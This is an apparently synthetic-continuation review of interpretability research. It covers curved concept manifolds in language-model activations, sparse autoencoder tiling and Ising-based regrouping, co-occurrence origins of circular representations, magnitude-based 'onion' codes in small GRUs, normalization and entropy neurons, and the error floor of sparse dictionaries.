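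T-Tech also found SAE latents that each peak at a particular count, and the peaks are spread over almost the full range of counts. In Llama and Gemma 2, the directions of these latents span nearly the whole curve. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the curve's three main dimensions at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model placed line breaks much less accurately. Removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained the model to move its activations toward a perfect helix, without feedback on whether its line breaks were right. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the breaks.

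The trained model's helix was cleaner, but this explains little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied just the cleaner helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Similarly, in month arithmetic, training on ideal circles raised accuracy from 36 to 73 percent, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37 percent. The training must have changed something outside the dimensions they had picked out. The curve is a good training target, but the model uses more than the curve to do the task.

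*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same geometric pattern in tasks other than line breaking. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses it to track how much remains before a target length, for example when writing a sentence of exactly twelve words or ending a DNA sequence at the right place.

### How an SAE covers a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), the usual equation becomes an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

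x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each m is a point on one feature manifold, and only a few of the network's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a ray, the equation reduces to the linear sparse picture. Bhalla and colleagues use the equation as a model to reason with and do not claim that it holds for real networks.

An SAE could represent a manifold in two ways. In *subspace capture*, a small group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same group is active at every point. For example, three latents could serve as the axes for a helix, with their strengths giving the coordinates of each point. In *tiling*, different latents are active on different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling *shattering* if the stretches hardly overlap. They call it *dilution* if many overlapping latents are active at once and the whole group is much larger than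 the number of dimensions requires.

They also prove a recovery theorem for subspace capture. Suppose a manifold fits in k dimensions, the directions of exactly k latents span those dimensions, and no two directions in the dictionary have a dot product with absolute value above 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs the manifold with small error, an ideal search for sparse codes will reconstruct it almost as well using only those k latents.

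The proof allows negative strengths, but a standard SAE does not. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit on the absolute value of dot products is 0.33. With only positive strengths, two directions can produce only points in the wedge between them, so a full circle around the origin needs at least three directions. Any set of directions in a plane that covers the circle must include a pair with a dot product of −0.5 or lower, which breaks the limit. A standard SAE therefore can't meet the theorem's conditions even for a circle.

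Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on artificial activations whose underlying manifolds were known. They placed 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions, and made each activation by summing points from four of them. With very few latents active at a time, the SAE shared latents among unrelated manifolds. With somewhat more, it formed compact groups, and with too many, it spread each manifold thinly over many latents. The best number depended on the measure. Small groups of latents reconstructed their manifolds best when about four latents were active, but the links between latents separated the latents by manifold most clearly at 8 to 16. Four of these manifolds together need about ten dimensions on average, so capturing all four would take a number of active latents closer to the higher range.

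None of the five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B captured a manifold compactly. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the manifold's number of dimensions, a pattern classified as dilution. Some of the latents for calendar years followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others followed the decade. The latents show this division, which a smooth curve of years can hide. For weekdays, each latent covered the region around one day, which is consistent with a model that represents the days as seven separate states.

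### Putting the latents back together

If an SAE has divided a curve among many latents, a researcher needs some way to find which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose directions were similar, but the axes of a captured manifold can be perpendicular, and distant tiles on a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For each token, they record s = 1 for a latent that is active and s = −1 for one that is not. They then fit the probability of the whole pattern as

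p(s) ∝ exp(sum of J_ab s_a s_b over all pairs + sum of h_a s_a over all latents).

The number h_a accounts for how often latent a is active overall. The number J_ab measures the direct link between latents a and b after accounting for all the others, and is zero if there is none. Capture gives positive links, since the latents are active together. Shattering gives negative ones, since each latent excludes the rest, and dilution gives a mixture. The method groups latents with strong links of either sign, then checks that each group's activity varies in only a few dimensions.

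When applied to an SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups of latents for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new group for how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. In a small comparison with three latents each for colors, days and temperature, Ising links and a simpler measure of how often latents are active together both separated the groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not.

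But latents can have negative links without forming a curve. Latents for French and Korean text, for example, would also exclude each other, even though no continuous path connects the two languages. Checking that the latents span only a few dimensions helps only partly, because a handful of unrelated but mutually exclusive latents would pass too. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of regrouping a workaround, since many latents respond to more than one thing.

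### Do retrained SAEs favor the curve?

SAEs trained from different random starts often learn some different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves may be one reason, because many different sets of latents can tile the same curve. They compared SAEs of different designs and found that individual directions matched poorly, but the latents' activity on a given manifold had a similar structure across SAEs. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any SAE that reconstructs the same points well must preserve their arrangement.

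Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

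The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied similar subspaces in every run. The main directions of the unstable latents from one run accurately described those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using an artificial dictionary with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time.

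This makes shared subspaces a plausible cause of instability, but the step from there to curves is much less secure:

- The unstable latents in GPT-2 together fill about 60 percent of the available dimensions. That is hundreds of dimensions, while a circle needs two. They may contain many small manifolds, but the experiment doesn't identify any.
- They are mostly rare and respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them does little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions.
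- An SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty had only 0.3 percent unstable latents on the same activations, although it left 17 percent of the variance unexplained instead of 11 percent. The instability therefore depends partly on how the SAE is trained.
- In a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts at all, most latents were unstable.

In the line-breaking study, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. The larger dictionaries did not just use their extra latents to make finer tiles, although some splitting occurred. Three latents covered about 20 to 45 characters but responded most strongly to lines of different widths. The researchers suspect that the start of the line gives the tiling a fixed point. A circle has no starting point, so its tiles might be less stable. The study compared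 dictionary sizes but not repeated runs with different random initializations.

### Does steering favor the curve?

Steering along a curve usually works better than steering in a straight line. Besides weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues tested months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. For ages, distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.999 with distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. For letters, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.71. Partway along a straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the values being steered between.

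These results rule out treating the whole concept as one straight direction, but a group of latents can still follow the same curved path. For example, if two neighboring weekdays are about 51 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, setting both of their latents to a strength of about 0.55 gives the point on the circle halfway between them. As one strength falls and the other rises, the activation can follow the whole arc. Later layers receive the same vector whether we describe it as a point on a curve or as a sum of latents, so they must produce the same output. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, changing a single latent can push an activation off the curve, which is a reason to change latents together.

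The two descriptions differ in which other activations they allow. A dictionary lets the latents for 20 characters and 100 characters be active at once. A point on a curve stands for a single value, so uncertainty could only shorten the vector or move it to a value in between. One could test this by giving the model text whose earlier lines fit two very different widths equally well and checking whether both sets of latents become active. When Gupta and colleagues made two weekdays equally likely, the result looked more like a weakened single value than a mixture of two. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Claude handles uncertainty about its count, so the question is still open for the character curve.

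## Where does the curved geometry come from?

Text alone is enough to produce the circle of months, whether the circle is better described as a curve or as a set of latents. Word-embedding models, which learn only how often words appear near one another, also arrange the months in a circle, although they never answer questions about the calendar. A circle in a language model could therefore be a copy of a pattern in its training text, which makes it weaker evidence about the units the model computes with.

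### How co-occurrence makes a circle

A word-embedding model such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, and training moves the vectors of words that often occur together closer to each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result about what such training finds. It approximates a large table M, whose entry for words i and j is

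M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j measure how common each word is. The entry is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Training adjusts the vectors to make their dot products match these entries.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February have the same entry as June and July. They call this *translation symmetry*. Each row of the months' table is therefore the row above shifted by one place, which makes the table a *circulant* matrix. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the lists of numbers that it only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. For a circulant matrix, they are always sines and cosines. Each leading eigenvector, multiplied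 by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the words' coordinates along one main axis of variation. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue, so together they trace a circle.

The seven days of the week show how this works. Suppose the entry is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighboring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Monday's row is

(1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6),

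and the cosines of the days' angles around the week are

(1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62).

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.25, which is 1.25 times Monday's cosine of 1. Tuesday's row gives 0.78, which is 1.25 times Tuesday's cosine, and the same factor applies to the other days and to the sines. The first two coordinates therefore put the days on a circle of radius √(2/7 × 1.25) = 0.60, with Monday at (0.60, 0), Tuesday at (0.37, 0.47) and Wednesday at (−0.13, 0.58).

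Two more pairs of eigenvectors go around the circle two and three times per week, with radii of 0.36 and 0.24. These higher frequencies bend the loop out of its plane. For values on an open line, such as years, they produce ripples like those on Claude's character-count curve.

The days appear in calendar order because words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant ones. Symmetry alone doesn't produce this order. If the entries were 0.6 for days two apart, 0.3 for days three apart and 0.2 for neighboring days, the order around the largest circle would be Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

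### Tests on real text

Karkada and colleagues computed the table for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. The entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between them, and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. The word vectors for months formed the predicted circle, and so did Gemma 2 2B's activations for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Irregularities in the text also affected the geometry. For example, the word vectors for years have kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily.

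The theory usually gets the relative sizes of the circles right but not their absolute sizes. Its proofs cover only word-embedding models, so for Gemma the evidence is a close resemblance. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the match for word vectors, using a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval alone explained 87 percent of the variance in the months' entries. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

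Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. If the co-occurrence of two objects in the sky depends only on the angle between them, their vectors should follow spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. They found this pattern for stars and other celestial objects in five of the seven language models they tested.

In the most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they changed only the entries and deleted no sentences. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, whose vector also reflects the verb "may"). The dot products between the months' vectors were even close to the entries'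 original values.

The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, so with enough of these words, changing the 144 entries for the months makes no difference. The circle therefore reflects seasonal patterns across the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on how often the months appear together.

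### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the text, and ask when distances in activation space match distances between a concept's values. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance d² between the values.

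They prove that, under these assumptions, lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths on the concept's own scale. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. If s is about 1 − cd² for values a small distance d apart on that scale, the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart, and adding up many of these small gaps gives the length of a path. Straight-line distances between points on the curve are not proportional in this way. On the weekday circle, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is when measured along the circle, but only about 2.25 times as far in a straight line.

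To check the theory, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbors and measured distances along the links. For the dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with distances on the calendar. The evidence for colors was weaker. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 did not fit at first, because recent years were too far apart. The correlation was 0.99 after they replaced each year by log(2019 − year), using the year of GPT-2's release. This scale makes the step from 1998 to 1999 almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, which is plausible for a model trained on more text about recent years. But they chose it after the ordinary calendar scale had failed, so the good fit is only weak support for the theory.

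For the text embeddings, they also had to keep only the first few principal components, although the discarded ones often had clear structure. Karkada and colleagues' results suggest why this helps. If similarity falls exponentially with the interval d between two values, the squared distance between the representations of close values grows in proportion to d rather than d², which violates the second assumption. Keeping only the first few sines and cosines smooths the curve, so the assumption holds again.

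### Features of the activations or features of the model?

If text statistics can produce a circle, finding one doesn't show that the network treats it as a unit, nor does it rule out one-dimensional features. Peng and colleagues plotted how strongly small sets of latents were active, ignoring the latents' directions, and still found curved shapes, for example among color names. These curves appear because the latents' strengths rise and fall together across texts, and they would appear even if all the latents' directions were at right angles to each other. Peng and colleagues picked the sets by inspection, so their results show that this can happen but not how often.

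Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai, another interpretability researcher, make a more general argument. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which describe the statistical structure of the activations compactly, from *features of the model*, which make the network's computation as simple as possible to describe. Methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, such as SAEs, will tend to find the first kind. They give several reasons:

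- Activations can contain patterns that the network ignores. Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as unrelated numbers. The curve will still appear in its activations.
- A dictionary can divide a curve in the wrong places. An SAE might cover a curve with 500 latents when the network uses 100 directions, spaced most finely where its later computation needs precision.
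- Computation leaves by-products. If ten neurons together approximate x², later layers may read only the one direction in which their outputs add up to x². Nothing in the ten activations distinguishes that direction from the other nine dimensions.

A related worry is how researchers score latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that a reliable method should separate what a network has learned from artifacts of the data or the architecture, and reports that common scores fail to do this.

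Some readers replied that activations are still worth studying, even though they can be misread in these ways. An activation contains all the information later layers can get from that position, so it is a sensible place to start. Bushnaq answered that the same is true of the raw neurons, which describe the activation perfectly but explain very little. Others replied that researchers can change a candidate feature and check whether the output changes as expected. Bushnaq and Chughtai accept using information about later computation, but say that needing it is part of their point. Their argument is strong against reading a list of the network's units directly off its activations, but much weaker against using activations to find candidates and then testing them.

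Analyzing more layers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One reader pointed out that if a layer only rotates an unused curve, a crosscoder will find the curve both before and after that layer. Examining the weights alone isn't enough either, because the same weights can have different effects on different kinds of input.

### Inherited and still useful

A pattern can come from the data and also be useful to the network. Language models are trained to predict text, so they can use regularities in it. Karkada and colleagues think that language models use this geometry. They prove that a linear probe can recover a value such as a year from only the first few sines and cosines, and that the error shrinks as more are added.

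A circle of months can help even when a network does no arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues took lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and trained a small network to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and then rebuild it. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". When both words were present, the overlap between their directions helped the network rebuild "Christmas", whereas the usual account of superposition treats such overlap as harmful interference. When the network had enough dimensions, the months' directions were at right angles to each other and the circle disappeared. The circle therefore saved space, and asking whether a network uses it makes sense only for a particular task.

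A model can inherit a pattern from its training data without a linear probe being able to read it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the number vectors of every model it examined. The same periods appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. But among several types of network trained on identical data, a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from a transformer and only at chance from an LSTM, an older design. The LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but other differences among the vectors for numbers with the same last digit hid it from the probe.

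Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds using circles with these same periods, but apparently not using the circle of months, even though that circle also matches a pattern in text. We therefore can't tell whether a network uses a shape from its origin in the data.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Fu and colleagues changed the training data by replacing every number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The repeating patterns survived in the transformer's vectors, but the probe could no longer read the last digit better than chance. The frequencies are therefore enough to produce the patterns, but reading the last digit depends on how numbers occur with words and with one another. Even when a probe can read the digit, the model may not use it.

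A second approach removes the correlations from the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give compass directions between cities and showed it each pair of cities only once, so it had no co-occurrence patterns to copy. A map still formed, because the task required coordinates. Keeping only the coordinates in each city's vector lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only the coordinates lowered it to 22 percent.

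Large language models are hard to retrain on altered text, so researchers have to rely mostly on interventions. Interventions need controls, because *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a subspace can have the intended effect by activating a different pathway from the one the model normally uses.

Another test uses the distortions in a curve. If GPT-2 compares years by their distance along its curve, it should order 1998 and 1999 more accurately than 1900 and 1901, which lie much closer together. The test would need to control for how often each year appears in text, since the model may have learned more about recent years. A stronger version would move the activations for 1900 and 1901 further apart along the curve and check whether the model then orders them more accurately.

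## Can a network store information in magnitude instead of direction?

Small recurrent networks can learn to store several items along the same direction and distinguish them only by magnitude. This does not fit even Olah's wider definition of linearity, which a circular representation of the weekdays satisfies. There is no good evidence yet that transformers store items this way, although they use the length of an activation for other purposes.

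### Two digits in one number

Suppose a network has to remember the digits 3 and 7 but has only one number to store them in. It could divide the second digit by ten and add it to the first, which gives 3.7. Rounding down recovers the 3, and subtracting 3 from 3.7 and multiplying the result by ten recovers the 7.

A linear readout can only multiply the stored number by one constant and add another. Across all hundred pairs of digits, the best linear readout explains 99 percent of the variance in the first digit but only 1 percent in the second. The second digit climbs from 0 to 9 as the stored number goes from 3.0 to 3.9, then drops back to 0 at 4.0, and a linear function can't reproduce that pattern. Reading the second digit requires first extracting the first digit by rounding down, which is a nonlinear step.

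Vectors allow the same trick. Take three tokens whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

A network could store two tokens by writing the first at full size and the second at 0.4 times that size. "A, B" then becomes A + 0.4B = (0.8, 0.35). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The largest is with A, so the first token must be A. Subtracting A leaves 0.4B, which points in B's direction, so the second token is B. "B, A" gives a different vector, (−0.1, 0.87), and "A, A" gives 1.4A.

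A dictionary with these three directions could rebuild all of these vectors perfectly. But anyone who read its strengths in the usual way would conclude that A was strongly present and B weakly present, when the network had actually stored their order.

### The repeat task

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in gated recurrent units (GRUs). A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single state vector. A GRU updates each entry of that vector by the rule

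new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate,

where the candidate depends on the current token and the old state, and z is a gate between 0 and 1.

The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received the token it had just produced as its next input. The state vectors had between 48 and 1,024 entries, or units.

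Csordás and colleagues first looked for linear storage. Their method rotates the state, assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position in the sequence, and replaces the dimensions for some positions with their values from another sequence. If every position has its own subspace, the network should output the mixed sequence. In a second version, they looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighboring tokens. Both versions failed on the smallest networks.

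The gates suggested another explanation. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, so each token ended up in its own units. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers therefore tried to replace the token at position j by adding

s(j) × (vector for the new token − vector for the old token), with s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b.

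They fitted one vector per symbol and the constants g, γ, β and b, which can differ between units, and left the GRU itself unchanged. The table gives the share of sequences that came out right, averaged over five networks of each size:

| Units | Repeat task | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
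| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues call the code in the small networks an *onion representation*, because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next.

The scaled-vector intervention also works on the largest networks, which store tokens linearly, so its success alone doesn't establish a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that separate constants for each unit let the formula imitate gates that close at different times. Because these constants can differ, a token's vectors at two positions might not be exactly parallel even in the small networks.

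The probe results are more convincing. From the final state of a 64-unit network, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 percent of the time, and a nonlinear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered it 4 percent of the time. A probe that read the dominant token, subtracted its scaled vector and then read the next token was right 97 percent of the time.

Linear methods work on networks this small when the code is mostly linear. Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own output as input. These networks solved the task too, but the pair intervention worked on 95 percent of sequences and a linear probe on 89 percent. The onion does save space, since it needs only 30 directions for the 270 combinations of symbol and position. But 64 units were enough for a mostly linear code, so lack of space can't be the whole reason for the onion.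 Feedback matters because the network uses it to determine which token to subtract next.

### Why a wider definition doesn't help

An onion meets Olah's addition condition because its state is a sum of token vectors. It fails the scaling condition because multiplying B's vector by 0.4 moves B from first to second in the sequence instead of making B weaker.

Counting "B in first place" and "B in second place" as separate features doesn't solve the problem, because they would lie on the same ray and no dot product could show which was present. Multidimensional features don't solve it either, unless the whole state counts as one feature, and then the linear picture explains nothing about what is inside that feature.

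The result therefore refutes the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it is weak evidence about how often they use other representations. The onion representation appeared only in small GRUs on an artificial task. It suits recall in a fixed order, because the network can't reach the fifth token without first removing four others, but most uses of memory don't follow such a strict order.

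Magnitude coding also needs precise arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues built a toy version that stores each token at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one, so the ninth token has about 0.0007 times the scale of the first. Trained GRUs still learned onions with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many units hold redundant copies. The researchers think language models might need similar codes because these models pack many features into a fairly small residual stream, but the study did not test any transformers.

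### What normalization removes and what it leaves

Transformers have an obstacle that these GRUs lack. Before an attention or MLP block reads an activation x, the model normalizes it. The older method, LayerNorm, computes

(x − mean of its entries) ÷ √(variance of its entries + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction of the mean. Either way, x and 2x look almost identical to the block that reads them. What this removes depends on where the information is:

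- **A feature's strength** survives if other features are present for comparison. With two features at right angles, (2, 1) and (1, 1) still point in different directions after rescaling. The linear picture already uses magnitude in this sense.
- **The length of the whole activation** is lost to the block. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) become the same.
- **Values layered at different scales** mostly survive, because normalization keeps their ratio. In the three-token example, "A, B" and "B, A" remain distinct, but "A, A" becomes the same as a single A.

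So normalization doesn't rule out an onion representation. A transformer also receives its own output as input, and it has many layers that could subtract one value to expose the next.

An activation's overall length can still affect the model's later computation. In the common *pre-norm* design, each block reads a normalized copy of the activation and adds its output to the unnormalized original. Suppose a block adds (0, 2). This turns the activation (10, 0) by 11 degrees, but turns (20, 0) by only 6 degrees. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) therefore interprets length as confidence, since later layers turn a longer activation less. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that attention layers with normalization easily learn outputs that don't depend on the scale of their input, but the residual stream restores that dependence.

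### Length as a control on confidence

Language models use length most clearly at the end, where they normalize the last activation and convert it into a score for each possible next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has large output weights but affects these scores mainly through normalization rather than directly.

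In a hypothetical example, the final activation has three entries. The first two are the scores of two tokens, and the third has an output weight of zero. RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 0) into scores of 1.64 and 0.55, which gives the first token a probability of 75 percent. If a neuron raises the third entry to 6, the vector gets longer, so normalization shrinks the scores further, to 0.77 and 0.26. The first token is still ahead, but its probability falls to 62 percent.

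In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found such *entropy neurons* in five model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 small, they fixed single neurons at their average value, once letting the normalization factor respond and once holding it constant. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the neuron's effect.

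The model does use the length of the whole vector here, and a method that traces only direct contributions to the scores would miss it. But the model still stores the amount of extra length along particular directions that the output weights ignore, and an SAE can find those directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies latents with this role in Gemma 2 2B. Removing one changed how spread out the model's predictions were, but much less when the normalization factor stayed fixed. The model therefore stores this information linearly and only reads it nonlinearly, though these latents are active too often to count as sparse.

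### Do concepts depend on length?

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether an activation's length carries concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. In seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they trained linear probes on the full activation, on the activation rescaled to length one, and on the length alone. Across four datasets, rescaling never changed accuracy by more than one percentage point. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews went from 92.5 to 92.4 percent. Probes trained on length alone scored between 45 and 58 percent, where guessing gives about 50.

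That is strong evidence that these concepts are not stored in the activation's overall length, but it is not evidence against an onion representation, because rescaling the whole activation preserves the ratios between layered values. A probe given only the length of an onion state would probably also do badly.

Length still mattered when Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models by turning activations toward a concept. Strong turns made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. At one strong setting, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 8.0 times its normal value. Lengthening the turned activations by 20 percent reduced this to 6.2 times and hardly changed how well the steering worked.

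*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect networks to store information mostly in direction. If a vector has d independent entries of similar size, its length typically varies by only about 1/√(2d) of its average, or 1 percent when d is 4,096, which is too little to carry much information. Guda measured variation of 2.3 to 3.6 percent in seven models, but only on 40 tightly constrained prompts that ask for one-word answers. On ten more varied collections of text, Aparin and Gaintseva found average variation of 6 to 9 percent in Llama and Qwen models and 53 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The assumption that entries are of similar size is also doubtful, because in many models a few enormous entries, which also distort measures of SAE error, make up much of the length.

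Guda also intervened on ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, changing only the dimensions least tied to the predicted token, which make up more than 99 percent of the total. Scrambling this part of the activation without changing its length altered the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much as halving its length did. Part of that difference comes from the size of the interventions, since scrambling moves a vector by about 1.4 times its length and halving moves it by only 0.5 times.

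### Equal changes to direction and length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated or rescaled activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. They chose the angle and the scaling factor so that both changes moved each activation equally far. For small changes, rotation raised the model's prediction loss 43 times as much as rescaling.

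Grammar showed the opposite pattern. The researchers tested whether the model preferred sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". With changes of about a quarter of an activation's length, rescaling lowered accuracy from 89.5 percent to 69.1 percent, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9 percent. They concluded that direction mainly guides attention, while length affects how the model processes syntax.

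The grammar result needs replication before it counts as strong evidence. The same rotations raised perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600, and it would be surprising if a model damaged that badly still handled agreement almost perfectly. The test also covered only 200 sentence pairs. Vardhan and Teja suggest that an activation's length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, but the correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounts for 2 percent of the variation in length. Rescaling an activation could harm the model without destroying stored information, because it changes how far each later update turns the activation.

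The pattern also depends on the model. The loss result held in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B but reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. This may be because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and the others use LayerNorm, though the models differ in other ways.

### Looking for layers

The GRUs encode position by scale, so a transformer might also encode position in a text by magnitude. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines attention heads that could have represented distance from the start of the text by the length of the vector they add, but that length correlates only weakly with position (at most 0.31). The vectors instead trace a smooth two-dimensional curve along fixed axes, a kind of geometry researchers have also found for other ordered quantities.

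Those heads handle one position at a time, so the result doesn't rule out storing several values in layers at different scales. A better test would give a transformer a list to hold in order and compare two edits of a single activation, one that swaps a linear subspace for each position and one that adds a scaled token vector. If the transformer stored the list as an onion, the first edit would fail and the second would work, and a probe would recover later items only after subtracting the earlier ones. The test would suit small transformers best, because the GRUs used onions only when they had few units.

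## How much do sparse dictionaries leave unexplained?

Researchers can measure how well a sparse dictionary fits a network's activations without knowing which codes the network uses. In language models, dictionaries that use a few dozen to a few hundred latents at a time usually leave between a tenth and a third of the variance unexplained. Replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions also makes its predictions noticeably worse. But the unexplained share depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and some published scores greatly overstate the fit.

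### A floor under the error

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Each SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest SAE, 65 percent of the latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

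A natural hope was that larger dictionaries would eventually remove the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested this on GPT-4 with TopK SAEs of up to 16 million latents. If the error followed a simple power law, it would keep falling toward zero as the dictionary grew. Their measurements fitted much better with a constant added. For n latents, k of them active at a time, the fitted error is

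exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. Gao and colleagues scale the error so that always guessing the mean scores 1, as with FVU. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 for one of 16 million, and 0.18 for an infinitely large one.

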